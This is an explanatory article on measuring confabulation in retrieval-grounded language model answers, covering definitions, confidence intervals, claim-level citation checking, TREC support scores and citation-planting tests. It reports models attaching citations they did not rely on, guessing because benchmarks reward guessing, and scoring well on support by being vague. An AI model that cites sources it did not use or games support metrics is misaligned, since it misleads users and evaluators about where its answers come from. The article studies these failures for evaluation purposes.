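# Detecting confabulation in retrieval-grounded language model answers: evaluation design and statistical power

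## Retrieval-grounded answers and what counts as confabulation

A large language model continues the text it receives, using patterns stored in its parameters during training. These patterns are of little help with a question about a company's expense rules, because the rules were probably never in the training data and may have changed since if they were. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes a retrieval-grounded answer, which is based on those passages and normally cites them.

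Retrieval-grounded answers can still contain confabulations, which are statements that an answer presents as grounded in the sources but that the sources do not support. An answer with at least one confabulation is an unsupported answer. Organisations that run these systems want to know how often they produce unsupported answers, but they can usually check only a few hundred of the many thousands of answers a system will write, and those checks can themselves be wrong. How much a good result shows depends partly on statistics, but first on what the checkers counted as an error.

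### One question through the system

An employee asks a hypothetical company's policy assistant whether unused holiday carries over into next year. One paragraph of the holiday policy sets a five-day limit on carry-over, and the next sets 31 March as the expiry date for carried-over days.

Before any questions arrive, software cuts every document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The stored chunks and their embeddings form the index. When the question arrives, the software embeds it too and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. Many systems then run a second model, a reranker, which reorders the chunks by relevance and keeps the top few. The software puts the selected chunks into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from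 those passages and cite them. If all goes well, the model writes that the employee can carry over up to five days and must use them by 31 March, with a link to the holiday policy.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval-augmented system, collected its wrong answers, and found errors from every stage. One error came from an oversized chunk. The question asked what system a housekeeping firm had for safeguarding assets and keeping its accounts accurate. The documents gave no answer, but the chunk mentioned plans for risk management, and the model presented those as the system. Search failed on a question about two companies' financing because every top passage concerned only one of them. The answer listed a $200 million acquisition as a financing activity, when the company had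 actually raised $100 million. In another case, the reranker promoted irrelevant passages that mentioned New York, and the model answered that a retailer traded on the New York Stock Exchange, although no document named an exchange.

The model can also misuse the passages it receives. In one example, it was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text was about 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company raised no funds that month. A policy assistant could make the same error by answering "there is no limit on taxi fares" when its passages do not mention a limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why models answer in such cases. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those tests reward guessing. The analysis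 covers models with and without search and retrieval.

Citations can also introduce errors. The model may attach the wrong link to a correct sentence, and some systems look for a citation only after generating the answer.

It is unclear whether retrieval or generation causes more errors. Among 377 errors that Leung and colleagues classified by hand, 43% began in retrieval and 25% in generation. Their automated classifier, run on a larger set, attributed about equal shares to the two stages, but it agreed with the human labels only 57.8% of the time. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the errors to generation. The researchers split medical questions into small sub-questions and had three models, all small or old by now, answer each one under three conditions: from the evidence alone, from the evidence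 plus the model's own knowledge, and with no evidence. They concluded that the model had relevant evidence and overrode it in 28.4% of cases, while the search had found nothing relevant in only 7.0%. The 28.4% is probably too high. They inferred an override when the evidence-only answer failed and an answer under one of the other conditions succeeded, but the same pattern would appear if the passages lacked the answer and the model had learned it in training.

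### True, supported, cited, used

A statement is the smallest part of an answer that someone can check on its own. The model's answer about holiday contains two statements, that the limit is five days and that the days lapse on 31 March. Each can be right or wrong in four respects.

| Property | An answer that lacks it |
|---|---|
| The statement is true | The search returns last year's policy, which has a ten-day limit. The assistant answers "ten days" and cites that policy. The limit is now five. |
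| The retrieved text supports the statement | The assistant answers that carried-over days lapse on 31 March. They do, but the paragraph with the date never reached the model. |
| The cited passage supports the statement | The model receives the holiday policy and answers "five days", but links to the sick-leave policy. |
| The model relied on the cited passage | Asked for the capital of Germany, the model answers "Berlin" from training, then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. |

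The Berlin example comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call reliance on the cited source "citation faithfulness" and the Berlin pattern "post-rationalisation". Nobody can tell whether a citation is faithful by reading the answer, because the answer and link are the same whether or not the model used the page.

The 31 March answer is true, but the passages the model received don't support it. Many employers use that date, so the model may have produced it from training. The answer does this employee no harm, and a checker with an answer key would mark it correct. It still counts as a confabulation, because the same process will eventually produce a common date that is not this company's, with equal confidence and a link to the same policy. A checker who searched the whole holiday policy would find the date and pass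 the answer, while one who read only the passages the model received would flag it. Teams need to decide beforehand which text counts as support, which here is the passages fetched for the question.

The ten-day answer has the opposite fault, because it is false but faithful to its source. A check of support will pass it, however careful the judge (the person or model that decides whether a source supports a statement). To find the error, someone has to compare the documents with the rules now in force. Some evaluators include this check in their definition of grounding. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools in 2024. It scored correctness separately from grounding, and required grounding in the law that governs the question. An answer that cites a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction fails this test, though a computer scientist might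 well call it grounded.

A passage can also support only part of a statement. If the policy limits carry-over to five days for permanent staff and the answer applies that limit to everyone, the passage supports the answer for permanent staff but not for others. Evaluators commonly grade support as full, partial or none, and the error rate can change considerably depending on whether they count partial support as an error.

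### The words in use

"Confabulation" has at least two other meanings in the literature. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the generative AI profile that the US standards agency issued that July, applies the word to erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence. It then extends the word to output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the system wrote earlier. Retrieved passages are part of the input, so the true but unsupported date plausibly falls under the extension, though not under the core definition. The profile also records an objection to the commoner words "hallucination" and "fabrication", which some commenters thought attributed human characteristics to software. (It is not obvious that "confabulation" escapes this.)

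*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation much more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions are identical. This definition is meant to exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. The paper's method samples several answers to one question and measures how much their meanings vary, so it suits inconsistent errors. A policy assistant that misreads the same clause in the same way every time would show no such variation. Each of its misreadings would be a confabulation by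 the definition used here, but not by the paper's.

The term "hallucination" is even looser. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning spread from output with no grounding in the input to output that is unfactual. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, keeps both senses, separating factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the prompt or the retrieved text. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and point out that their mathematical bound also covers the other common definition, output without grounding in the training data or prompt. The bound covers both because they assume the training data contain no errors, so no falsehood can be grounded in them. In a retrieval system, the sources may be out of date, and then some answers are hallucinations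 under only one of the two definitions.

The number of confabulations an evaluation reports can change severalfold depending on how the term is defined. Using automated labels, Leung and colleagues classified only 34 of 832 errors as fabricated content, which they note people often call hallucination, and another 178 as misinterpretation, where the model misused or misrepresented what it had retrieved. Many of those 178 answers presumably contain statements that the passages do not support. If all of them did, including them would make the count about six times as high. These figures are rough, since the automated labels matched human labels for the type of error only 40.3% of the time.

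### How "hallucination-free" becomes easy to claim

In 2024 Serena Wellen, a vice president at LexisNexis, wrote that the company's legal assistant delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". She acknowledged that no such tool could be fully accurate and that the promise covered only the linked citations. The promise means that the links lead to real documents. A vendor can guarantee this without checking the answer's text, by allowing only links that match an entry in its database.

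Magesh and colleagues show that this standard excludes little. They asked the same assistant for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It correctly cited a real case, but another judge had written the opinion. They add that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also pass. Their own definition counts a response as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that the company later changed the title of its post, which now describes the citations as "trustworthy".

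An adjective can also narrow which errors a reported rate counts. Pieces Technologies, which sells documentation software to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. In 2024 Healthcare Dive reported that the Texas attorney general considered the company's figures likely inaccurate; Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by them. Even if such a figure is accurate, a hospital still needs to know what "severe" covers and how often the software makes errors that fall just short of it.

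### Samples, rates and judges

Suppose the policy assistant will receive 10,000 questions next year. Those questions are the population, the set that a test should represent. A tester draws a random sample of 50, and people compare each answer with its retrieved passages. They find four unsupported answers, so the sample's error rate is 8%.

The rate across all 10,000 is probably not exactly 8%, since another 50 questions might have turned up two bad answers or seven. A confidence interval gives the range of population rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For four errors in 50, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%. The 95% means that if testers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Someone deciding whether to release the assistant may care only about how high the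 rate could be, and can ask for an upper bound alone. At 95% confidence that bound is about 17%, a little lower than the top of the interval because the 5% allowance for error is all on one side instead of split between two.

Power is the probability that a test detects a problem of a given size if the problem exists. If 2% of all answers are unsupported, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one unsupported answer. More than a third of such tests would therefore find none, even if the checkers made no mistakes.

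Checkers make mistakes, and sensitivity and specificity measure how often. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported answers that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported answers that it passes. Suppose an automated judge reads the same 50 answers, flags three of the four unsupported ones, and passes 44 of the 46 supported ones. Its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is about 96%, so its false-alarm rate is about 4%. The sensitivity estimate is based on only four answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

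An evaluation's results describe the population of questions its sample came from, which is easy to misidentify. Magesh and colleagues registered their 202 legal queries before running them, so they could not pick questions by how the tools performed. But they chose how many of each type to include, including 22 that rested on a false premise, and any overall rate applies to that mix. A law firm's own questions could produce a different rate.

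### A clean result

The company now runs what seems to be a proper test of its assistant. Testers write five questions on each of the company's 60 policy documents and put each of the 300 questions to the assistant once. A language model acting as judge compares every answer with the retrieved passages and flags any answer that contains an unsupported statement. It flags none, and management would like to tell staff that the assistant does not make things up.

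The testers wrote their questions from the documents, so presumably the documents answer each one. Staff will also ask about things that no policy covers. A model can wrongly answer "no" to such questions, and the test gave it little chance to make that mistake. Staff will also ask about some policies more than others. Holidays and expenses may account for half of their questions, but the test included five questions on each document, even the policy on office plants. The five questions on a document also share its chunks, so one badly placed break between chunks could spoil several answers. The company may therefore learn less from 300 answers in groups of five than from 300 unrelated ones.

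Nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, also. The 300 verdicts cannot distinguish an assistant that never confabulates from one with a low error rate and some luck, or from one with a fairly high error rate and a judge that passes almost everything, because all three could produce zero flags.

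## Checking each statement against the passage it cites

The judge in the company's test read each answer whole and gave one verdict. This is hard to audit because nobody can see which sentence the judge compared with which passage, or whether it skipped one. Evaluators who want a record they can inspect split the answer into statements and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. For each statement, they find the cited passage and the span within it, which is the exact text that should support the statement. Then they grade the support and combine the grades into a score. Every step can introduce errors, and some of these errors make an assistant look better than it is.

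### Splitting the answer

Suppose the policy assistant answers the holiday question with three sentences: "Staff can carry over up to five days of unused holiday. They lapse on 31 March. Managers usually approve requests within a week." The first two sentences link to paragraphs of the holiday policy, and the third has no link.

This answer is almost ready to check because each sentence makes one statement. Models often put several statements in one sentence, which then have to be separated. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that cuts the answer into sentences and uses a language model to split each sentence into claims. The model must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may" and "must". It receives only the answer, because a model that also had the sources might phrase the claims to fit them.

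A lost qualifier can cause errors in both directions. Suppose the policy lets staff carry over ten days with a director's approval, and the assistant reports this correctly. If the splitter shortens this to "staff can carry over ten days", the judge will flag a correct answer. Now suppose the assistant claims that staff can carry over five days without asking anyone, which is not in the policy. If the splitter drops "without asking anyone", the judge will pass an answer it should have flagged.

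Some evaluators avoid this risk by grading whole sentences, but long sentences are harder to judge. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that their model judge sometimes missed information at the end of a sentence and graded the whole sentence as supported. The choice of unit also changes the error rate. Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first makes four statements, one of them unsupported, and the second makes one supported statement. The error rate is 20% by statement but 50% by sentence, if partial support counts as a failure.

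Greetings, questions and advice need no source, so most checkers filter them out. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, sorted the pieces of each answer into types and checked only facts and claims. They added a type for reported claims, such as a mention of rumours circulating online, because the checker kept marking these as contradicted, as if the assistant had asserted the rumour itself. The filter removed between 11% of the pieces (for Perplexity) and 24% (for Qwen Chat). If it removes a factual statement by mistake, the statement goes unchecked and the mistake goes unnoticed.

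Tables are another gap. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked only running text. A check built that way would miss expense limits that a policy assistant lists in a table.

The second sentence of the holiday answer also needs rewriting, since "They lapse on 31 March" is unclear on its own. Vykopal and colleagues had a model replace pronouns, incomplete names and ambiguous references using the rest of the answer. Here the model should produce "Carried-over holiday days lapse on 31 March". It might instead produce "Unused holiday days lapse on 31 March", which is false if days above the limit lapse at the end of the year. The judge would then flag an error that came from the checker rather than the assistant. Storing the original sentence beside the rewritten one lets a reviewer catch this.

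### Finding the passage and the span

Models often write a paragraph and put one link at the end. Evaluators then have to decide whether that link covers the earlier sentences, and they have used at least three rules. TREC, a series of evaluations described below, counts any sentence without its own citation as unsupported. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Vykopal and colleagues compare uncited text with every source cited in the conversation.

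The same answer can get a different score under each rule. If the assistant had put a single link after "They lapse on 31 March", TREC's rule would count the first sentence as unsupported, while the other two would link it to its evidence. Onweller and colleagues' rule is probably closest to how models cite, but it can also apply a citation to sentences it was not meant to support.

The checker then has to open the source. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial search and research assistants, excluded about 15% of the cited web pages from calculations that needed their text, because the pages were behind a paywall or no longer available. The resulting figures describe all citations only if the unreadable pages support their statements about as often as the readable ones. Onweller and colleagues count a dead link as a failure on a separate test. Some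 of those failures come from sites that block automated visitors, so a person might still be able to open the link.

A page can also change between the answer and the check. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the source text from the system's own log, which they also used to discard citations to addresses the system had never retrieved. The company can do the same by storing the retrieved chunks with every answer. This fits the earlier definition of support, which is based on the passages fetched for the question, although an employee who follows the link later may see a different policy.

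Checking a statement against a long source requires a further search for the right span. Vykopal and colleagues split each source into 500-character pieces and gave the judge the five whose embeddings were closest to the statement's. If the supporting piece ranks sixth or lower, the judge does not receive it, and a well-founded statement fails the check.

Sometimes a claim is supported only by several parts of a passage taken together. Yu and colleagues give the example of a policy on free trials. The first sentence limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, the second limits it to new users who have verified their identity, the third gives the length of the trial, and the fourth allows eligible users one extension of seven days. An answer that offers verified new users a one-time, seven-day extension of the free trial needs the first, second and fourth sentences. Their checker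 first compares the claim with overlapping windows of two sentences and finds none that supports it. It then checks the claim against the whole text, combines the three sentences and passes the claim. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from checking each claim separately against small windows. The whole-text check helped more on some test sets than on others.

### Three ways to test a span

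The simplest test is exact matching, in which a program checks whether the quoted words appear in the source. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time and catches invented quotations, but the program has to ignore trivial differences such as line breaks.

An answer can quote a passage exactly and still misinterpret it, and exact matching won't detect the error. Suppose the holiday policy contains the sentence "Staff may carry over up to ten days" under the heading "Employees hired before 2015", and the assistant quotes that sentence to someone who joined last year. The quotation passes the check, but the policy doesn't support the answer because the section covers only employees hired before 2015.

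Hirsch and colleagues measured how often this happens in two research systems that copy snippets from web pages. They had a language model compare each snippet with its full page. In one system 3.8% of 189 snippets failed, and in the other 6.4% of 110, because losing the surrounding context had changed or obscured their meaning. The model may have misjudged some of these. Copied snippets were still among the most reliable text in either system, so requiring quotations probably helps, though a few quotations will mislead.

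An entailment model is usually a small model trained to estimate whether a statement follows from a passage. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small verifiers such as MiniCheck and HHEM match large judges on this task at a fraction of the cost, so a company could afford to run one on every answer its assistant gives. However, many such models return only a number. An auditor who sees a score of 0.32 for an answer knows that something is probably wrong, but not which statement to check. Someone also has to decide how low a score must be to count as a failure.

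The third option is to prompt a general language model. Thakur and colleagues used a judge prompt that suggests putting "according to the citation" before the statement and asking whether the result is accurate. A prompted model can apply a company's own rules, such as how to treat partial support, and can return the span it relied on. It costs more, and its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt.

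A language model can also invent the supporting span. Hirsch and colleagues therefore use a program to confirm that each span the model extracts appears word for word in the source, and a further prompt to test whether the spans together support the sentence. If a check fails, the model tries again, and if it keeps failing, they exclude the sentence from the results. Those sentences are presumably harder than average, and many may be unsupported, so excluding them could make a system look better than it is.

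Even a careful checker misses many hallucinations. On 408 answers that annotators had labelled twice, Yu and colleagues' checker flagged 71.8% of the answers with hallucinations, and 84.5% of its flags were right. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two percentages, was 0.776, against 0.424 for the next-best detector. On a larger set, the lead was much narrower (0.845 against 0.724). A checker's published ranking may therefore not hold on a company's own documents.

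### The TREC scale, precision and recall

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs every year, gives research groups the same questions and documents and compares what their systems produce. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, human judges and GPT-4o graded 45 entries on 36 questions, using three grades, each with a weight.

| Grade | Relation between the sentence and the cited passage | Weight |
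|---|---|---|
| Full support | The passage supports all the information in the sentence | 1 |
| Partial support | The passage supports some of the information but not the rest | 0.5 |
| No support | The passage supports no part of the sentence | 0 |

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, illustrate the grades with a document about American sport. The document gives no support to a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training. It partly supports a sentence that mentions Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers and adds that inequality persists. It fully supports a sentence calling the societal impact of sport "multi-faceted". That claim is so general that many documents would support it, so a system can raise its score by being vague.

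Two formulas turn the grades into scores for an answer:

Weighted precision = sum of the weights ÷ number of citations judged

Weighted recall = sum of the weights ÷ number of sentences in the answer

If the five-day limit covers only permanent staff, as in the earlier example of partial support, the assistant's first sentence scores 0.5. The second sentence is fully supported and scores 1. The third has no citation, so it counts toward recall but not precision. Precision is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

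The uncited sentence lowers recall because recall counts all three sentences in the answer. It does not affect precision because it has no citation to judge. Precision alone is therefore easy to inflate. An answer of ten sentences with one good citation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Real entries also show this gap, including one from 2025 that scored 0.51 on precision and 0.31 on recall.

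Recall has a different weakness as a measure of confabulation, because a low score can mean that the assistant makes things up or only that it leaves out citations. The sentence about managers, for example, scores zero even if a retrieved passage contains exactly that claim.

TREC's judges also grade only the first passage that each sentence cites. In 2024, entrants could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long, and the organisers could not afford to have them all read. The organisers chose to judge more questions instead, and the human judges still made about 11,000 assessments. When the human judges worked from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same grade as they did in 56% of cases.

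Grading each sentence against only its first citation misses different things depending on how a system cites. If the assistant writes "You can carry over five days until 31 March" and cites the paragraph on the limit and then the paragraph on the date, the judge reads only the first and grades the sentence as partly supported. A system that puts its best citation first and then adds irrelevant ones loses no points, so precision can't penalise excessive citation as it is supposed to. When every sentence has at least one citation, precision and recall are equal.

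Neither score measures whether the answer is useful. The 2025 entry with the highest support scores, 0.84 on both, covered only 16% of the subtopics in the questions. That was the lowest coverage of the 20 entries that people assessed in full. The entry with the best coverage, 70%, scored 0.36 on support. Upadhyay and colleagues used somewhat different sets of questions for the two measures, but that can't explain such a large contrast. A team that tunes its assistant only for support may end up with one that mostly repeats safe sentences.

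Averaging also hides whether an answer contains an invented statement, which is what management cares about. An answer with two partly supported sentences has the same score as one with a fully supported sentence and an invented one. Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule that fails the whole answer if it contains a single contradicted or baseless claim. This is the right rule for estimating the rate of unsupported answers, but it makes the result depend heavily on answer length. If 5% of statements are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 40% of answers with ten statements will contain at least one unsupported statement.

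### What the checks have found

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), introduced a pipeline called SourceCheckup and tested seven models with it, using 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search, now an old model, lacked support from the sources it cited, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. The unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain responses. If they fell at random, only about a third of responses with three statements would be fully supported, and fewer of the longer ones.

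*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Onweller and colleagues measured the gap between existence and support in deep research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations. For 14 models, they checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the statement.

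For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. The paper calls this measure factual accuracy, but a true statement also fails if the cited page does not contain it. Some failures may also come from the rule that applies a citation to earlier sentences. The number of questions is also unclear, because the paper describes 130 but reports success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, that fit 30 questions per model better.

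The same researchers then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. This table gives the share of statements supported by the page they cited.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, though the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page as the material grows. That is plausible, but an agent with two tool calls probably writes a shorter report that stays closer to its few sources. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any setting with ten or more calls in this experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than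 at any setting in this experiment.

DeepTRACE checks more thoroughly than TREC does, by comparing every statement with every source the answer lists. It uses two grids, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs in which the statement cites the source. A relevant statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources support it.

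In the paper's illustration, an answer makes seven citations, four of them accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7. The second grid contains ten supporting pairs, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10. This design detects support in a second or third citation, and in a source that the answer lists but does not cite. It can still miss support that depends on combining two sources, because it treats each source separately. It also requires about 80,000 judgments for 303 questions put to nine systems. The researchers used a language model to make these judgments, which correlated only moderately with human ones.

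In results from August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode left 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported, and Perplexity's left 97.5%. Citation accuracy in the research modes ranged from 79.1% for GPT-5 to 50.3% for Gemini, although the paper's text gives Gemini's figure as 40.3%. Perplexity's numbers are hard to reconcile, since 58% of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support. The relevance filter may be part of the reason, because it kept fewer than a quarter of Perplexity's statements.

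Vykopal and colleagues found much higher support rates at around the same time. They asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, and found support for between 74% and 86% of the statements in the answers. GPT-5 with web search scored 84.5%, whereas DeepTRACE found 58.9% of the relevant statements from GPT-5's search mode unsupported. The assistants had an easier task in Vykopal's study, since fact-checkers had published articles on those claims. The two teams also used different judges, filters and ways of finding spans. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed, but a support rate means little without a description of how it was measured.

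*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current benchmark traces a claim through its citation and the source passage to the reliability of the source. Vykopal and colleagues come fairly close, because they also rated the credibility of the websites. Sources they rated credible supported 81% of Perplexity's statements, while sources of any kind supported 86%.

The newest results come from Hirsch and colleagues, who published in August 2026. They tested three open-source research systems on 20 tasks and measured citation recall, here the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. They then traced each failure back through the system and sorted it into one of four types:

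- The sentence says something that the material given to the model does not support.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation of its own.
- The sentence has support but no citation.
- The sentence has citations, but they do not cover everything it says.

Only the first type is a confabulation. It accounted for about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. If the errors are spread evenly over the failing sentences, confabulations affected roughly 13% of AI-Q's sentences, 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent had less than half of AI-Q's citation recall but apparently confabulated less. One of its faults was citing its own internal notes instead of the web pages they came from, which a developer can fix without changing what the model writes.

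All of these studies used the open web, where sources are long, numerous and sometimes contradictory. An assistant that answers from 60 company policies has an easier task, and its rate of unsupported statements could be much lower. The company can still use the same method. If its checkers record missing links and unsupported statements separately, the developers can see which of the two they have to fix when a score is low.

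## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A statement can pass every check in the last section even if the model ignored the passage it cites. Suppose the paragraph with the holiday expiry date reaches the model this time, and the assistant answers "31 March" with a link to it. The model may still have written the usual date from training and then attached a paragraph that seemed to fit, which is post-rationalisation, as in the earlier Berlin example.

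A support check passes the answer whether the model took the date from the policy or wrote the usual date, because it only compares the statement with the passage. If the company later moves the deadline to 30 April, a model that took the date from the policy will give the new one, but a model that wrote the usual date may keep writing it. A support check should then catch the error if someone runs it again after the change.

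Recent models mostly follow a document that contradicts their training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before a factual question, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from training and then received the sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models followed it less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. A policy assistant's first answer resembles the first condition, though its answer to a follow-up question may be closer to the second.

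Old documents add to the risk. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), models sometimes chose an obsolete statement over a newer one when given both. The obsolete values often matched common knowledge and the updates contradicted it, so training may have influenced the choice. The same error could occur if a company leaves last year's policy in the index.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a few stray words in some other passage should not affect a faithful citation. Their test has four steps:

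1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in place and the original source still available.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

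A 2024 study applied this test to Command R+, a model that Cohere built for retrieval-grounded answers, using questions that Wikipedia can answer. The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the text was added to a random document, 55% when it was added to a document the model had cited for something else, and 57% when it was added to one the model had judged relevant but not cited.

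The 57% is the share that a deliberate trick could affect among answers that repeated the original statement (63–70% of answers did), not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, and the test counted any citation of the altered passage, so in some cases the model may have kept its original citation and added a second.

### A reproduction with a control

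Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on four models with about 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other groups had trained from it, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers but not for citations, and Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether this training had improved the agents' citations anyway.

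They took about 500 questions from each of four datasets and gave every model the same five passages per question. Each sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so a citation of the altered passage had to replace the original one. The planted text was the four consecutive words with the most characters in total. After the second run, a program found the new sentence most similar to the old one and checked its citation.

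In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's plot summary.

This table shows how often the citation moved when the words were added to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

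| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For Qwen, the 95% interval runs from 10.4% to 17.8% on Natural Questions and from 1.8% to 3.9% on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan computed these intervals by resampling whole questions, since sentences from one answer are related. They describe the Wikipedia rate as roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the three datasets. The combined rate for all three is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. They could not tell whether RAGTruth's rate is lower because of its web text or its longer answers. Either way, a rate from one collection is a poor guide to another, and the policy assistant's rate could be quite different from all of these.

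The rates also leave out many questions. The models replied "I don't know" to between 15% and 52% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, and the researchers discarded every answer that broke the citation format.

None of the agents clearly improved on Qwen. R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.8. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that their samples gave 80% power to detect a shift of about 7 points, and conclude that the training did not produce a large improvement. But 7 points is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions and more than its rate on RAGTruth. If training had prevented a third of the moved citations on Natural Questions, this study could easily have failed to detect it.

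The reproduction's most useful addition is a control run without the planted words. A model might cite the chosen passage anyway, so the researchers subtract that rate:

Effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

They tried three places for the planted words. The figures below are for Qwen on Natural Questions.

| Passage that receives the words | With planting | Without planting | Difference (points) |
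|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

The control in the first row must be zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the researchers ran the models in a mode that gives the same output for the same input. The model therefore repeats its first answer, which did not cite that passage for that statement. The control in the second row had to be measured, because the unrelated passage itself changes the input. Across all models and datasets, the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when nothing was planted in it.

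In the third row, Qwen cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, but these rates are high because of how the passages were selected. The researchers altered only passages that the first answer had already cited, and they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The rate without planting was therefore 100% by design, and altering the passage made Qwen cite it less often. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the effect was between 10.6 and 19.7 points.

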